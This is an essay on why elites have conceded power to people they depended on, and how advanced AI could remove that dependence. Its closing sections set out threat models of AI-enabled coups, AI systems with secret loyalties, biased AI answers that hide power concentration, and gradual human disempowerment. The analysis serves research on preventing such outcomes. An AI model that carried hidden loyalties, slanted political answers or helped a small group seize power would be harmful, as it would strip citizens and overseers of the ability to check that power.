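Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, tested whether the earnings of Florentines in 2011 could be predicted from what people with the same surname had earned in 1427. They estimated the 1427 earnings for each surname using a tax census from that year, which recorded the surnames, occupations and assets of about 10,000 households. They could match about 800 surnames, which covered 52,000 modern taxpayers.

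Barone and Mocetti found an elasticity of about 0.04, which means that people today earn about 0.4 per cent more, on average, if the bearers of their surname earned 10 per cent more in 1427. People whose surnames were at the ninetieth percentile of earnings in 1427 earned 5 per cent more in 2011 than people whose surnames were at the tenth. The same comparison for property gives a gap of 12 per cent. When Barone and Mocetti reassigned the modern surnames at random a million times, fewer than 1 per cent of the trials produced a link as strong as the real one. People whose surnames had been common among the lawyers, bankers, doctors or goldsmiths of 1427 were also more likely to work in the same occupation.

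It is surprising that any of the advantage has lasted this long, even though little remains. If an advantage shrinks by the same proportion each generation, 85 per cent of it must survive each time for 4 per cent to remain after about twenty generations. Modern studies of parents and children usually find that less than 60 per cent survives one generation. Barone and Mocetti suggest that mobility was much lower in the fifteenth century and that grandparents may influence their grandchildren beyond what parents pass on. Even so, a 5 per cent gap in earnings is far too small to keep a family in an elite.

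The links between families are also uncertain, because a shared surname doesn't prove descent. Someone called Mattei may have moved to Florence from elsewhere in 1850. False links like this probably make the estimate too low, and it rose slightly when Barone and Mocetti gave more weight to rare or typically Florentine names. Families who left the city or died out are missing, which could bias the estimate in either direction. Barone and Mocetti ran several checks and found little sign of such bias, though they accept that they can't rule it out.

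China's Communist revolution attacked inherited advantage much more directly. The new government took land from landlords and rich peasants around 1950, and during the Cultural Revolution of 1966–76 it closed schools and persecuted people with the wrong family background. In *Persistence Despite Revolutions*, Alesina, Seror and colleagues (2020) combined local archives with modern censuses and household surveys, and found that the revolutions reduced inequality in the short run but the old pattern of advantage then returned. In the 2021 revision of the paper, people whose grandparents had belonged to the old elite earned about 16 per cent more than others and had around 11 per cent more years of schooling.

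Land can't explain this, because the families had lost it. Alesina and colleagues point to skills and values that parents taught at home, and to surviving ties between relatives. The study can only include families with descendants still in China, so it misses those who fled to Taiwan or Hong Kong, who were probably among the richest.

Before the Civil War, about half of the wealth in the American South consisted of enslaved people, and emancipation wiped out that wealth for white slaveholders. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) compares white households that were equally wealthy in 1860 but held different shares of their wealth in slaves. By 1870 the households with more slaves had lost substantially more. By 1900 their sons had almost caught up with the sons of the other households, and by 1940 their grandsons had caught up completely.

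In a 2019 draft, Ager and colleagues tested several explanations for the sons' recovery. Skill in running plantations does not seem to explain it, because sons also recovered in towns and in counties that grew little cotton. Marriage is a more plausible explanation, since the sons tended to marry into other former slaveholding families that had lost less than their own, and such connections could help them start a business or find an office job. Ager and colleagues say they cannot isolate the exact cause.

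"Recovery" here means that sons caught up with other white Southerners, while the South as a whole fell behind the North. By 1870 white Southerners held at most half the wealth of Northerners who had been equally rich in 1860, and about a quarter of this loss persisted among their sons in 1900. Ager and colleagues attribute the lasting gap to weak Southern farming and the growth of Northern industry.

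### Legal and actual power

Slaveholders lost political rights as well as property, but they regained control of the South's governments within a generation. To explain such recoveries, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in 2008 distinguished *de jure* power, which the law gives to whoever can vote or hold office, from *de facto* power, which comes from money, weapons and the ability to organise. A reform that extends the vote changes only *de jure* power.

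Suppose a new constitution gives poor farm workers a majority of the votes. Landowners still profit from low wages, and because they are few, each has a lot to lose. Each therefore has reason to spend more on lobbyists, bribes or armed men than when the law protected them. The workers would also gain from organising, but each worker's share of the gain is small and each can hope that others will do the work. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite's extra spending can cancel part or all of the reform's effect. They called complete cancellation a "captured democracy", in which elections continue but economic policy still favours the old elite.

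The South after 1865 fits this account well, because the planters and their allies used actual power to recover legal power. Constitutional amendments ended slavery and gave Black men the vote, but plans to redistribute the planters' land had failed by 1866. State legislatures passed vagrancy laws that let the police arrest Black people who had no job, and laws that punished employers for luring away one another's workers. Other laws gave landowners first claim on a tenant's crop. White militias attacked Black voters, and from 1890 new state constitutions used poll taxes and literacy tests to take the vote away from most of them.

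The theory's weakness is that it fits almost any outcome, whether a reform fails completely, partly or hardly at all. A more useful version would predict that reforms last when they also remove the elite's means of fighting back. Comparing the South with China offers some support for this. Southern planters kept their land and their organisations, and they returned to power. Chinese landlords lost both and did not regain control of the state as a group, although their grandchildren earn more than average. But the two cases differ in so many other ways that this evidence is only suggestive.

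### Families, positions and rules

Studies of family persistence look for families that stayed near the top, so they reveal less about how many newcomers joined them. *Elite Formation and Family Structure in Prewar Japan* (2025), which uses successive editions of a Japanese directory of prominent people, illustrates the difference. The sons of men in earlier editions were about 0.1 per cent of the men born in the relevant years but about 3 per cent of the people in the twelfth edition, which made them some thirty times as likely to appear in it as chance would predict. Yet about 97 per cent of the people in that edition had no father in the earlier ones. The directory grew a great deal, so some of their fathers may have been prominent enough for a later edition, but many of these people could still have been newcomers.

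In Chile, old families lost ground in politics over a longer period. *Elitism in the Aisle* (2026) follows 298 elite surnames through the country's Congress from 1834 to 2020. People with these surnames made up 49 per cent of members in the 1860s and 11 per cent in the 2010s. Their share dropped suddenly by about 11 percentage points in 1925, when Chile adopted a new constitution. The real fall was probably steeper, because the list includes only surnames that still had high social standing in 2020 and so leaves out old families that had declined by then. But the study measures only seats in Congress, and some families may have left politics because business had become a better source of influence.

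A family can therefore keep part of its wealth for centuries without keeping power. As Mills pointed out, an elite can also take in newcomers while keeping control over entry. The Catholic Church is a clear example. Its priests may not marry, so no pope can lawfully leave the office to a son. But popes appoint the cardinals, who elect the next pope. In the Soviet Union, party committees kept lists, known as the *nomenklatura*, of important posts and people fit to fill them. Many of the officials they chose were children of workers or peasants. Both institutions would look open in a study of surnames, although outsiders had no say over who entered.

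This kind of control over entry is common, and the American colleges and law firms have a weaker form of it. Their gatekeepers favour people like those already inside, but they compete with one another, so a rejected applicant can still succeed elsewhere. Full closure is rarer. In Venice, it required a single council that could make law for the whole city and a secret police to defend it.

Elites have also opened their ranks when they needed something from outsiders. Venetian nobles gave seats to rich commoners around 1300 because they feared a revolt, and again in the seventeenth century because they needed money for a war. Law firms want partners who will attract clients, so few can hire only people whose company they enjoy. The circulation of elites that Pareto described may result as much from such needs as from the decay of the people at the top.

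## Why elites have needed other people

Most ruling groups, including Venice's nobles, have had to bargain with outsiders because they needed other people's work, taxes, military service, administration and acceptance.

A landowner earns nothing from an estate that nobody farms. In 1297 Edward I of England, short of money for a war with France, had to promise not to levy war taxes again without the common consent of the realm. In 1917 soldiers in Petrograd refused to go on firing at crowds, and the tsar abdicated within days. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor, but civil servants would not carry out his orders, workers went on strike, and he gave up after four days. A government needs less force to get labour, taxes and service from people who think it has the right to rule, because they will obey without a soldier standing over them.

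Kapp failed because officials and workers withheld things he needed. The premise that dependence limited past elites is about this power to withhold. But a crowd can also frighten rulers who need nothing from it, because it might revolt, and the best-known formal model of why elites make concessions is based on that threat.

### The price of preventing a revolt

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, ask how much a rich elite must give up to stop a poor majority from overthrowing it. Let a country's total income be 1, of which the elite receives *s* and the majority receives 1 − *s*. A revolt always succeeds, but it destroys a share *c* of all income, and the majority divides what remains. The majority therefore gains by revolting if

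1 − *c* > 1 − *s*, which is the same as *s* > *c*

When this holds, the elite can prevent the revolt by making the majority as well off as a revolt would. The majority has 1 − *s* and could get 1 − *c* by revolting, so the elite must give up the difference, *s* − *c*.

| Elite's share (*s*) | Cost of revolt (*c*) | Majority's income now | Majority's income after a revolt | Concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
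| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.05 | none |

An elite with nine-tenths of all income may still have to make concessions, just as one with six-tenths does. If a revolt still cost only 0.4, the richer elite would have to concede 0.5. Whenever *s* is greater than *c*, the elite ends up with exactly *c*, however much it started with, so getting richer does not make it safer. The elite in the last row doesn't have to concede anything because a revolt would destroy more than the elite owns.

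In the full model, taxation wastes some income, so the elite pays slightly more than the poor majority receives. The poor revolt if even their preferred tax rate would transfer too little.

The cost *c* includes destruction, such as burnt factories. Acemoglu and Robinson also use it loosely for the difficulty of organising, since each person can hope that others will take the risk. Successful rebels find ways to get people to take part anyway. The political scientist Samuel Popkin, whom Acemoglu and Robinson cite, described how Vietnam's Communists split their revolution into small local tasks that quickly benefited the peasants who took part, and gave land to peasants who cooperated, although the party preferred collective farms. Anything that makes such organising harder, including AI surveillance, raises *c*.

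The model leaves out a lot. It treats the elite as a single actor, so no general or rich family ever sides with the rebels. It assumes that the majority shares the gains equally and that people consider only their income, not justice or religion. In this simple version, the elite also cannot use force, though the book adds repression later.

The model leaves out work, which is its most important omission for the premise about dependence. Incomes are fixed, so the majority cannot reduce the elite's income by going on strike. The elite doesn't need the majority for anything, but still has to pay them because they can revolt. If an elite replaced its workers with machines and took their wages, *s* would rise, and the elite would have to concede more if a revolt remained as easy as before.

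### Broken promises and the vote

People can rarely keep up the threat of revolt for long. Acemoglu (2024), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, a set of lecture slides, presents a version in which the majority can revolt only in some years. Each year the chance of this is *q*. In quiet years the elite has no reason to pay anything, and the majority knows it. To people deciding whether to revolt, a payment that comes only in years of threat is worth this fraction of a permanent one:

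1 − β(1 − *q*)

Here β is the weight that people give to next year's income compared with this year's. If β is 0.95 and a threat arises in one year out of ten, the fraction is 0.145. In the table's first case, the majority wants the equivalent of 0.2 of the country's income every year. To match that by paying only in years of threat, the elite would have to pay about 1.4 times the country's income in each of them, which is impossible. If a threat arose every other year, 0.38 of the country's income would be enough, and an elite with 0.6 might be able to pay it. A majority that can rarely revolt is therefore harder to buy off when it gets the chance.

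In June 1381, English peasants angry about a poll tax marched on London and met Richard II, who was fourteen. He agreed to abolish serfdom and let them rent land cheaply, and many of them went home. Once the authorities had regained control, he withdrew his promises.

Acemoglu and Robinson use this problem to explain why elites have sometimes extended the vote. A promise of lower rents lasts only as long as the elite wants to keep it, but the vote gives people a lasting legal power to choose the policy, even after the threat of revolt has passed. Acemoglu allows for an elite that keeps its promise in quiet years because it fears punishment at the next revolt. That fear reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the elite can credibly promise only what it would later find worth giving.

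On this account, people can keep the vote after they can no longer make the threat that won it. How long they keep it depends on whether the elite can take it away, as white elites in the American South did to Black voters after 1890.

### The supporters a ruler has to pay

Even a ruler with nothing to fear from the population has to satisfy the officers and officials that Mosca thought every ruler relied on. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues developed this idea into selectorate theory, most fully in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The "selectorate" is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader, and the "winning coalition" is the members of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the winning coalition is roughly the half that elects the government. Under a military regime, the winning coalition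 may be only a few dozen officers.

The size of the coalition affects what the ruler buys with public money. Suppose he has $1 billion to spend. If he needs 1,000 supporters, he can give each $1 million. If he needs ten million, each would get $100, and most would probably prefer clean water or better roads, which benefit everyone else too. According to the theory, leaders of democracies provide more public goods because they need too many supporters to bribe them all, whether or not they are better people than autocrats.

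A ruler can pay his supporters less to stay loyal when the selectorate, the group of people eligible to be supporters, is larger. A challenger needs defectors to help him take power but may drop them afterwards. If he will need 1,000 supporters, a defector has about an even chance of keeping a place when 2,000 people are eligible, but only a one in a thousand chance when a million are. Supporters in the larger group therefore have more to lose by defecting. This would help to explain why some dictators maintain parties with millions of members.

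Other political scientists have questioned the statistical evidence for the theory. Countries with large winning coalitions are mostly democracies, so it is hard to tell whether the size of the coalition improves government or whether free newspapers, courts and opposition parties do.

Rulers can also reward insiders with something other than money. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, Kaire (2026) argues that when dictators opened their economies to private business, they threatened party officials and officers, because newly rich outsiders might push their way into the regime. Where these insiders were strong enough to remove the leader, he reassured them by repressing the opposition. Mexico's presidents, for example, cracked down on opponents they had long tolerated. Kaire says that about half of all autocracies followed a similar path after such reforms.

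A ruler's dependence on a few insiders protects those insiders and can make everyone else worse off. This dependence isn't permanent, because new sources of wealth can let a leader promote allies who owe their position to him. Kaire suspects that China's AI companies may serve this purpose.

### Governments that live on oil

If rulers listen to people because they need taxes, a government with another source of money should listen less. A rentier state lives on income from a resource and so needs little tax from its citizens. Oil makes this easy because a few fields can earn a government a great deal of money with few workers. Political Violence at a Glance's *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (2018) sums up the expected result as "no taxation, no representation".

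Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He predicted each country's score on a democracy scale from 0 to 10 from its oil exports five years earlier and its income, religion and previous score. Relying on oil as much as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in the mid-1990s lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points. Exports of minerals such as copper had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. Farming employs many more people for the same value of exports, and most of the income goes to private sellers instead of the state. This contrast is consistent with rulers listening more to people whose work they need.

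Ross found less support for the idea that taxes are the main reason. When he added data on personal and corporate taxes, the estimated effect of oil fell by only 17 per cent. Adding military spending, which might pay for repression, reduced it by 6 per cent. Higher taxes were linked to more democracy a year later, but the link disappeared after two or three years. It should have lasted longer if citizens were slowly bargaining for rights in return for taxes.

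Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo denied in 2011 that there was any such curse. Oil countries differ from other countries in many ways, and some might have been dictatorships even without oil, so they used data going back to 1800 to compare each country with its own past. They found no sign that growing reliance on oil made a country less democratic. Ross had already noted in 2001 that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared countries only with themselves.

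Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, replied that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that oil had clearly hindered democracy since about 1980. Foreign companies took much of the income until governments in developing countries gained control of it in the 1970s. The political scientist Ranjit Lall later used statistical methods to fill in missing data, and his results supported Andersen and Ross. Their explanation makes sense, since oil can't free a government from taxpayers if a foreign company keeps the money. But they proposed the change of period after seeing the results, so it is less convincing than a prediction would have been.

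Declining oil production offers a better test, because countries do not usually run out of oil for political reasons. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 producers past peak output. Ten years later, 33 had become more democratic. Some would have done so anyway, but after fifteen years the producers' democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to other countries, and by about 20 points among the larger producers. New oil seems to help dictators stay in power. *Resource discoveries and the political survival of dictators* (2024) estimates that a giant discovery cuts an autocrat's risk of losing power by 30 to 50 per cent.

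Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, say that researchers still disagree about whether the curse exists, but that there is substantial evidence that oil stabilises authoritarian rule. That narrower claim seems the safest, because it is about keeping a dictatorship in place, which is easier than turning a democracy into one.

Norway is hard to explain if rulers are accountable only because they need taxes. In 1995 its fuel exports were worth about 13 per cent of its national income, slightly more than Iran's share in 1983, yet Ross found no visible harm to its democracy. Norwegians had universal suffrage by 1913 and found oil in the North Sea in 1969. Their elected governments went on taxing them heavily and put much of the oil money into a public fund. Norway also fits Ross's estimates, in which oil does less harm to democracy in richer countries.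 For a country of twenty million people with no previous oil exports, exporting $10 billion of oil a year would lower its democracy score by 0.93 points if the average income were $800, but by only 0.16 points if it were $8,000.

Norway shows that a government can have a large income of its own and still answer to voters. But Norway was rich and already had working courts, parties and elections, so it cannot show what would happen elsewhere. *Oil discoveries and democracy* warns that an average across countries may hide large differences of this kind. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) compares a state that taxes AI instead of workers to a rentier state. A state that taxed AI this way might resemble Norway or Saudi Arabia, depending on who controlled it when the money arrived.

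King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia took little tax from his subjects, and foreigners did most of the work in private companies. Yet in early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, he announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. The spending looks like a concession to win acceptance from people whose unrest he feared, which is what Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts.

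### Mass armies and taxes on the rich

Even rulers who could do without taxing their subjects have needed them as soldiers. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that the need for soldiers explains much of the rise in taxes on the wealthy. They compared tax rates in twenty countries over two centuries and found that top rates before 1914 were low almost everywhere, even where most men could vote, so democracy alone does not explain the increase.

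During the First World War, the top rate of American income tax rose from 7 to 77 per cent. In France it rose from 2 per cent in 1915 to 50 per cent in 1920. Countries that stayed out of the war, such as Sweden and the Netherlands, raised their rates much less. Scheve and Stasavage attribute the difference to an argument about fairness. The state had forced young men to risk their lives while many owners of capital stayed at home and profited from war orders, so politicians could demand that the state conscript wealth as well.

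This argument doesn't require soldiers to have threatened a revolt. But governments at war also needed huge sums of money, and after 1917 many feared that the Russian Revolution would spread. With so few countries to compare, it is hard to separate the effects of needing soldiers, needing money and fearing revolution. Needing soldiers also didn't reliably lead governments to grant political rights. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, but the Soviet Union raised one of the largest conscript armies in history without allowing free elections.

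Governments began to need fewer soldiers long before modern AI. In a 2014 article with Massimiliano Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage argue that railways made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century by moving and supplying millions of men, and that precise long-range weapons later made such armies less useful. The United States ended the draft in 1973, and its top rate of income tax fell from 70 per cent in 1980 to 28 per cent in 1988. Many other things contributed to the tax cuts, but the timing is consistent with the wealthy having paid more partly because everyone else had to fight. American democracy survived the end of the draft, and elections continued throughout.

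### Labour after the Black Death

The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population between 1347 and 1351, leaving landowners with too few people to farm their land. If people gained power simply because others needed their work, peasants all over Europe should have benefited.

In England, Parliament tried to hold wages at their old level in 1351, but lords competed for tenants, and serfs left for places that offered better terms. The rebels of 1381 failed to win their demands from the king, but individual peasants gradually gained much of what the rebels had wanted by leaving their lords. Serfdom had almost disappeared by 1500.

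Serfdom became stricter in eastern Europe. A Polish law of 1496 severely restricted peasants' right to leave their villages, and from 1520 peasants owed their lords at least one day of unpaid work a week. In Russia, a legal code of 1649 abolished the time limit for lords to reclaim runaway serfs.

The economist Evsey Domar explained in 1970 why a shortage of workers could lead landowners to use force against them. Where land is plentiful and workers are few, free workers can demand almost everything they produce, so a landowner can collect little rent unless he stops them from leaving.

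The historian Robert Brenner argued in 1976 that the result depended on how strong each side was. Many western villages had long managed their common fields and defended their customs together. Villages east of the Elbe were often newer, and lords had organised their settlement, so their peasants were less able to resist. Other historians put more weight on towns, where runaway serfs could go, and on weak eastern kings, who let nobles run the local courts.

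The comparison is imperfect, because the plague may have killed fewer people in Poland, and the harshest eastern laws came more than a century later, when western cities were buying more eastern grain. But it still refutes the idea that being needed gives people power. Slavery in the American South is an even clearer counterexample, because planters depended almost entirely on people who had no legal right to refuse to work.

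Dependence therefore explains only part of why elites have made concessions. They have made them to people who could leave, strike, refuse orders or revolt, and needing those people made the threats to leave, strike or refuse orders stronger. An elite could escape this pressure by replacing the people it needs, but eastern landlords, who still needed their peasants, escaped it by taking away their freedom to leave.

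## How AI could reduce that need

Landlords in eastern Europe could stop their peasants from leaving, but they still needed them to farm. Advanced AI might let an elite do without most people's work.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so whoever runs them has to keep people alive, educated and reasonably cooperative. They suspect that this need for people does more than voting to keep the systems serving them, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a society without it. If machines took over the work, the need would disappear, and so would much of people's deliberate influence, since a strike achieves little when the employer can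 replace the strikers.

AI threatens the leverage of people who are free to withhold what others need, above all workers and voters in democracies. How much leverage they could lose depends on which of those needs AI can meet instead.

### Production

An employer can do without a worker only when machines do nearly all of the worker's tasks. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks that take equal time, and a machine starts doing nine of them. The worker can now spend all day on the tenth and serve ten times as many customers, so her work may become more valuable. Once a machine can do the tenth as well, no employer will pay her more than the machine costs. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete. Good wages during the transition would not prove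 that workers were safe.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, describe "pyramid replacement", in which AI might replace a firm's office staff from the most junior upwards. They imagine an AI system in 2030 that works 20 per cent faster and 10 per cent better than any junior employee and costs $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than the employee would. At first, most firms would dismiss no one, but they would hire fewer graduates and leave posts empty when juniors were promoted. A recession or a bad quarter would then give managers a reason to dismiss the remaining juniors. Better systems would replace middle managers and then senior ones, and firms that resisted would lose business to cheaper competitors. Drago and Laine admit that the last stage, a company with no human staff, is speculative, and that regulation, unions, cost or sceptical managers could slow the earlier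 stages.

Young workers' position in 2026 is consistent with the start of this process. In an August 2026 update of their Stanford study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. They did not find widespread displacement, and the gap may partly have other causes, such as overhiring of programmers during the pandemic. Kulveit and colleagues suggest another possible cause. If firms expect AI to take over junior work soon, they have less reason to train people for it, so hiring can fall before AI can do the job.

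Most firms have barely begun using AI. In a Census survey, the share of American firms that reported using it rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to August 2026 articles by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share reporting that AI had any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

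Software is the field where AI has advanced furthest, and it shows why profits may lag. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found increases in coding activity of up to 180 per cent. Software releases rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. A simple calculation shows how coding and releases could grow so differently. If writing code takes 36 per cent of the time needed for a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, the release takes

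0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 0.77

of the time it took before, so a team can produce 30 per cent more releases. The real shares may differ, but the principle holds. People still decide what to build, check that it works and find customers, and a software company needs them until AI can do that too.

The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete is growing quickly. Drago and Laine cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that it doubles every seven months. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and the UK AI Security Institute later estimated about four months for a stricter version of the measure. But Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that a person had needed to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

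Owners depend on exceptional people as well as ordinary ones. Drago and Laine point out that talent has always been hard to buy. Investors struggle to recognise it outside their own field, it is scarce, and the best people often care more about their work than about an offer. AI would remove these obstacles if an investor could pay for a thousand copies of an AI as capable as a brilliant researcher, all willing to do dull work.

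Firms also need people as customers. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and that wages pay for much of it. If wages collapsed, many shops would fail. Drago and Laine reply that owners and states could keep buying land, energy, computing power and machines from one another. No single firm can prevent a collapse in consumer demand by keeping its own staff, because its wages support only a tiny part of the total.

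In late 2026 AI is furthest from replacing physical work. It cannot repair a roof or wash a patient, and Drago and Laine expect general-purpose robots to arrive later than AI that can do any office job. Forecasts of full automation vary widely. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, and a 50% chance that it would automate all human occupations by 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that the researchers had not thought very precisely about either question.

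### Tax revenue

A government could do without taxes on workers if AI companies and their customers earned enough profit to fund it and it could collect a share. In that case, Drago and Laine expect it to behave like a rentier state. Schools and hospitals would cost money without producing taxable workers, so rulers would have less reason to pay for them. They call this loss of incentive to invest in people the "intelligence curse".

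Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Norway gets about 30 per cent from oil, the Democratic Republic of Congo about a third from mining, and Saudi Arabia about 75 per cent from oil. If other countries came to rely this heavily on AI companies, Drago and Laine would conclude that the curse was taking hold. But their list includes Norway, which treats its citizens well, so the share alone predicts little about how a government will treat its people.

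Rich governments are still far from living on company profits. In the 2024 fiscal year, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied about 84 per cent of American federal revenue, and corporate tax about 11 per cent. A government that lived on the profits of five companies would have to listen to them, because they could threaten to invest elsewhere. Citizens would lose leverage to the companies, and officials might end up no freer than before.

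Kulveit and colleagues add that paying citizens an income out of AI profits would make them depend on the state for money, when the state used to depend on their taxes. They call this "shifting the burden", because the measure would protect people from the labour market but leave them more exposed to the government.

### Administration

Large undertakings have always required many willing people. In her 80,000 Hours profile, Hadshar writes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. This limits what leaders can do, because some of these people will object, leak documents or work slowly when they disapprove. An AI workforce that did the work and obeyed would remove this limit.

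Governments have practical reasons to adopt AI even if nobody in them wants more power. Kulveit and colleagues list lower cost, faster and more consistent decisions, and competition with other states. They add that AI systems, if people can control them, do not take bribes, build their own power bases or refuse orders on grounds of conscience. Rulers would welcome the first two qualities for the public's sake as well as their own. The absence of conscientious refusal is more worrying, because officials who refuse orders can help defeat people who seize power unlawfully, as German civil servants did in 1920.

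Automation can remove officials' judgement even without advanced AI. From 2016 Australia's welfare agency used a computer system to compare tax records with benefit claims and demand repayments. Staff had previously looked into about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and the system could raise about that many a week. It calculated debts as if people had earned the same amount every fortnight, so it charged many who owed nothing. The government dropped the method in 2019 after a Federal Court case and later refunded hundreds of thousands of debts.

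Today's AI can read a claim, compare it with the rules and draft a decision far better than that system could. It still makes mistakes that a careful clerk would not, and someone has to be accountable for the result. In the Australian case, lawyers and judges put things right. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to move into law as well, starting with drafting and interpreting it. Statutes might then become too complex for citizens to use without their own AI. A court that relied on the same AI systems as the ministry would be a weak check on the ministry, even with a human judge.

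### Force

Military technology has changed how many people rulers need in the past. Drago and Laine, drawing on *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), a study of competition between states, contrast bronze weapons with iron ones. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could have bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield in chariots. Iron was common enough to arm a large part of the population, so mass infantry replaced the chariots, and power and wealth became less concentrated. AI weapons could shift military power back towards a small elite if few people could afford or control them.

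Rulers' fear of the population can matter more than their need for its taxes. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, each under a single autocrat. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, argue that oil-rich autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's sultan did. Drago and Laine doubt that revolt would remain a credible threat with advanced AI, because rulers could detect nearly all plots early and use drones against the rest.

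Monitoring a population and using force against it are separate abilities, and AI is much closer to the first. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people in 1989, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, in addition to its informers. Software can now transcribe calls, read messages and recognise faces with a fraction of that staff. In 2022, Moscow's police used facial-recognition cameras in the metro to detain people they thought might protest. But East Germany's government fell even though it was well informed. Its security forces had plenty of warning before about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989, and they did not shoot.

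To replace unwilling soldiers, a ruler would need machines that could hold streets and buildings against a crowd. Drones can already kill at a distance, and some can follow a target without a pilot, but they do not search houses or guard a ministry for a month. Ukraine made more than a million drones in 2024 but still lowered its conscription age from 27 to 25 that April because it was short of soldiers.

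Distrust of AI is another obstacle. Hadshar notes that people who want power may hesitate to use AI in a takeover if they think it might turn on them. This protects the public only while the distrust lasts, and a ruler in danger of losing office may take the risk anyway.

### Persuasion

Rulers might still need people's consent, but it would give people no bargaining power if an elite could produce it at will.

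AI has made its most striking progress in persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A campaign or government that relies on volunteers and paid persuaders could therefore do without many of them.

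This is good evidence that AI can replace persuaders, but weaker evidence that it can control a country's opinions. People who have agreed to a conversation are easier to influence than people who refuse one. A donation is also a single act, whereas a government needs people to stay loyal through rising prices and lost wars. Rivals can use the same systems, so the advantage depends on whether one side has much better AI or controls how people hear from the other.

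Hadshar considers such control a danger in its own right. As people come to ask AI systems about politics, the companies that build these systems could bias the answers in their favour, deliberately or through careless training. People would then find it harder to notice that power was becoming concentrated, and to organise against it. She calls this epistemic interference and says it is the least studied of the dangers she describes.

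Kulveit and colleagues argue that an ideology that ruined its followers used to die out because it needed living people to spread it. In the longer term, they argue, AI systems could keep producing and repeating ideas no matter what those ideas did to the people who held them. Nothing like this is happening yet, since AI systems still write mostly for human readers and at human request.

### Whether power would be seized or would drift

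If these needs fell away, power might shift suddenly in a coup or gradually without one. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that a few people who control loyal AI systems might be able to stage a coup without the soldiers and officials who could once refuse to take part. They identify three conditions that would make this more likely: AI systems openly loyal to a leader rather than to the law, systems with loyalties that others do not know about, and a small group with sole access to the most capable AI. They warn that company executives as well as heads of state could seize power this way, even in established democracies, where coups have been extremely rare.

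Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could gradually lose influence without a coup. Companies automate because their competitors do, governments automate to save money and keep up with other states, and voters accept it because services improve. This can happen even if each decision is sensible and each AI system does exactly what its user asks. Elections may continue, though politicians rely on AI to work out which laws to pass and even what the law is. In the milder version, people grow richer while their share of economic power shrinks. In the severe version, they can no longer afford land, energy or food, because machines put these to more profitable use.

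In her profile, Hadshar describes power grabs, economic forces and epistemic interference, and reports that the experts she consulted disagree about which matters most. In her illustrative story, an American company has AI that matches human researchers by 2029. Fear of China leads the government to put all AI development under a council of officials and executives. By 2032 AI companies supply most federal tax revenue. By 2035 the company's executives could seize control of the council, but they don't need to, because their systems write most of the council's proposals and evaluate the alternatives. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, summarises her view as "extreme concentration could come without a coup". Hadshar said in the interview that she would worry only about moderate concentration if AI never advanced beyond its current level.

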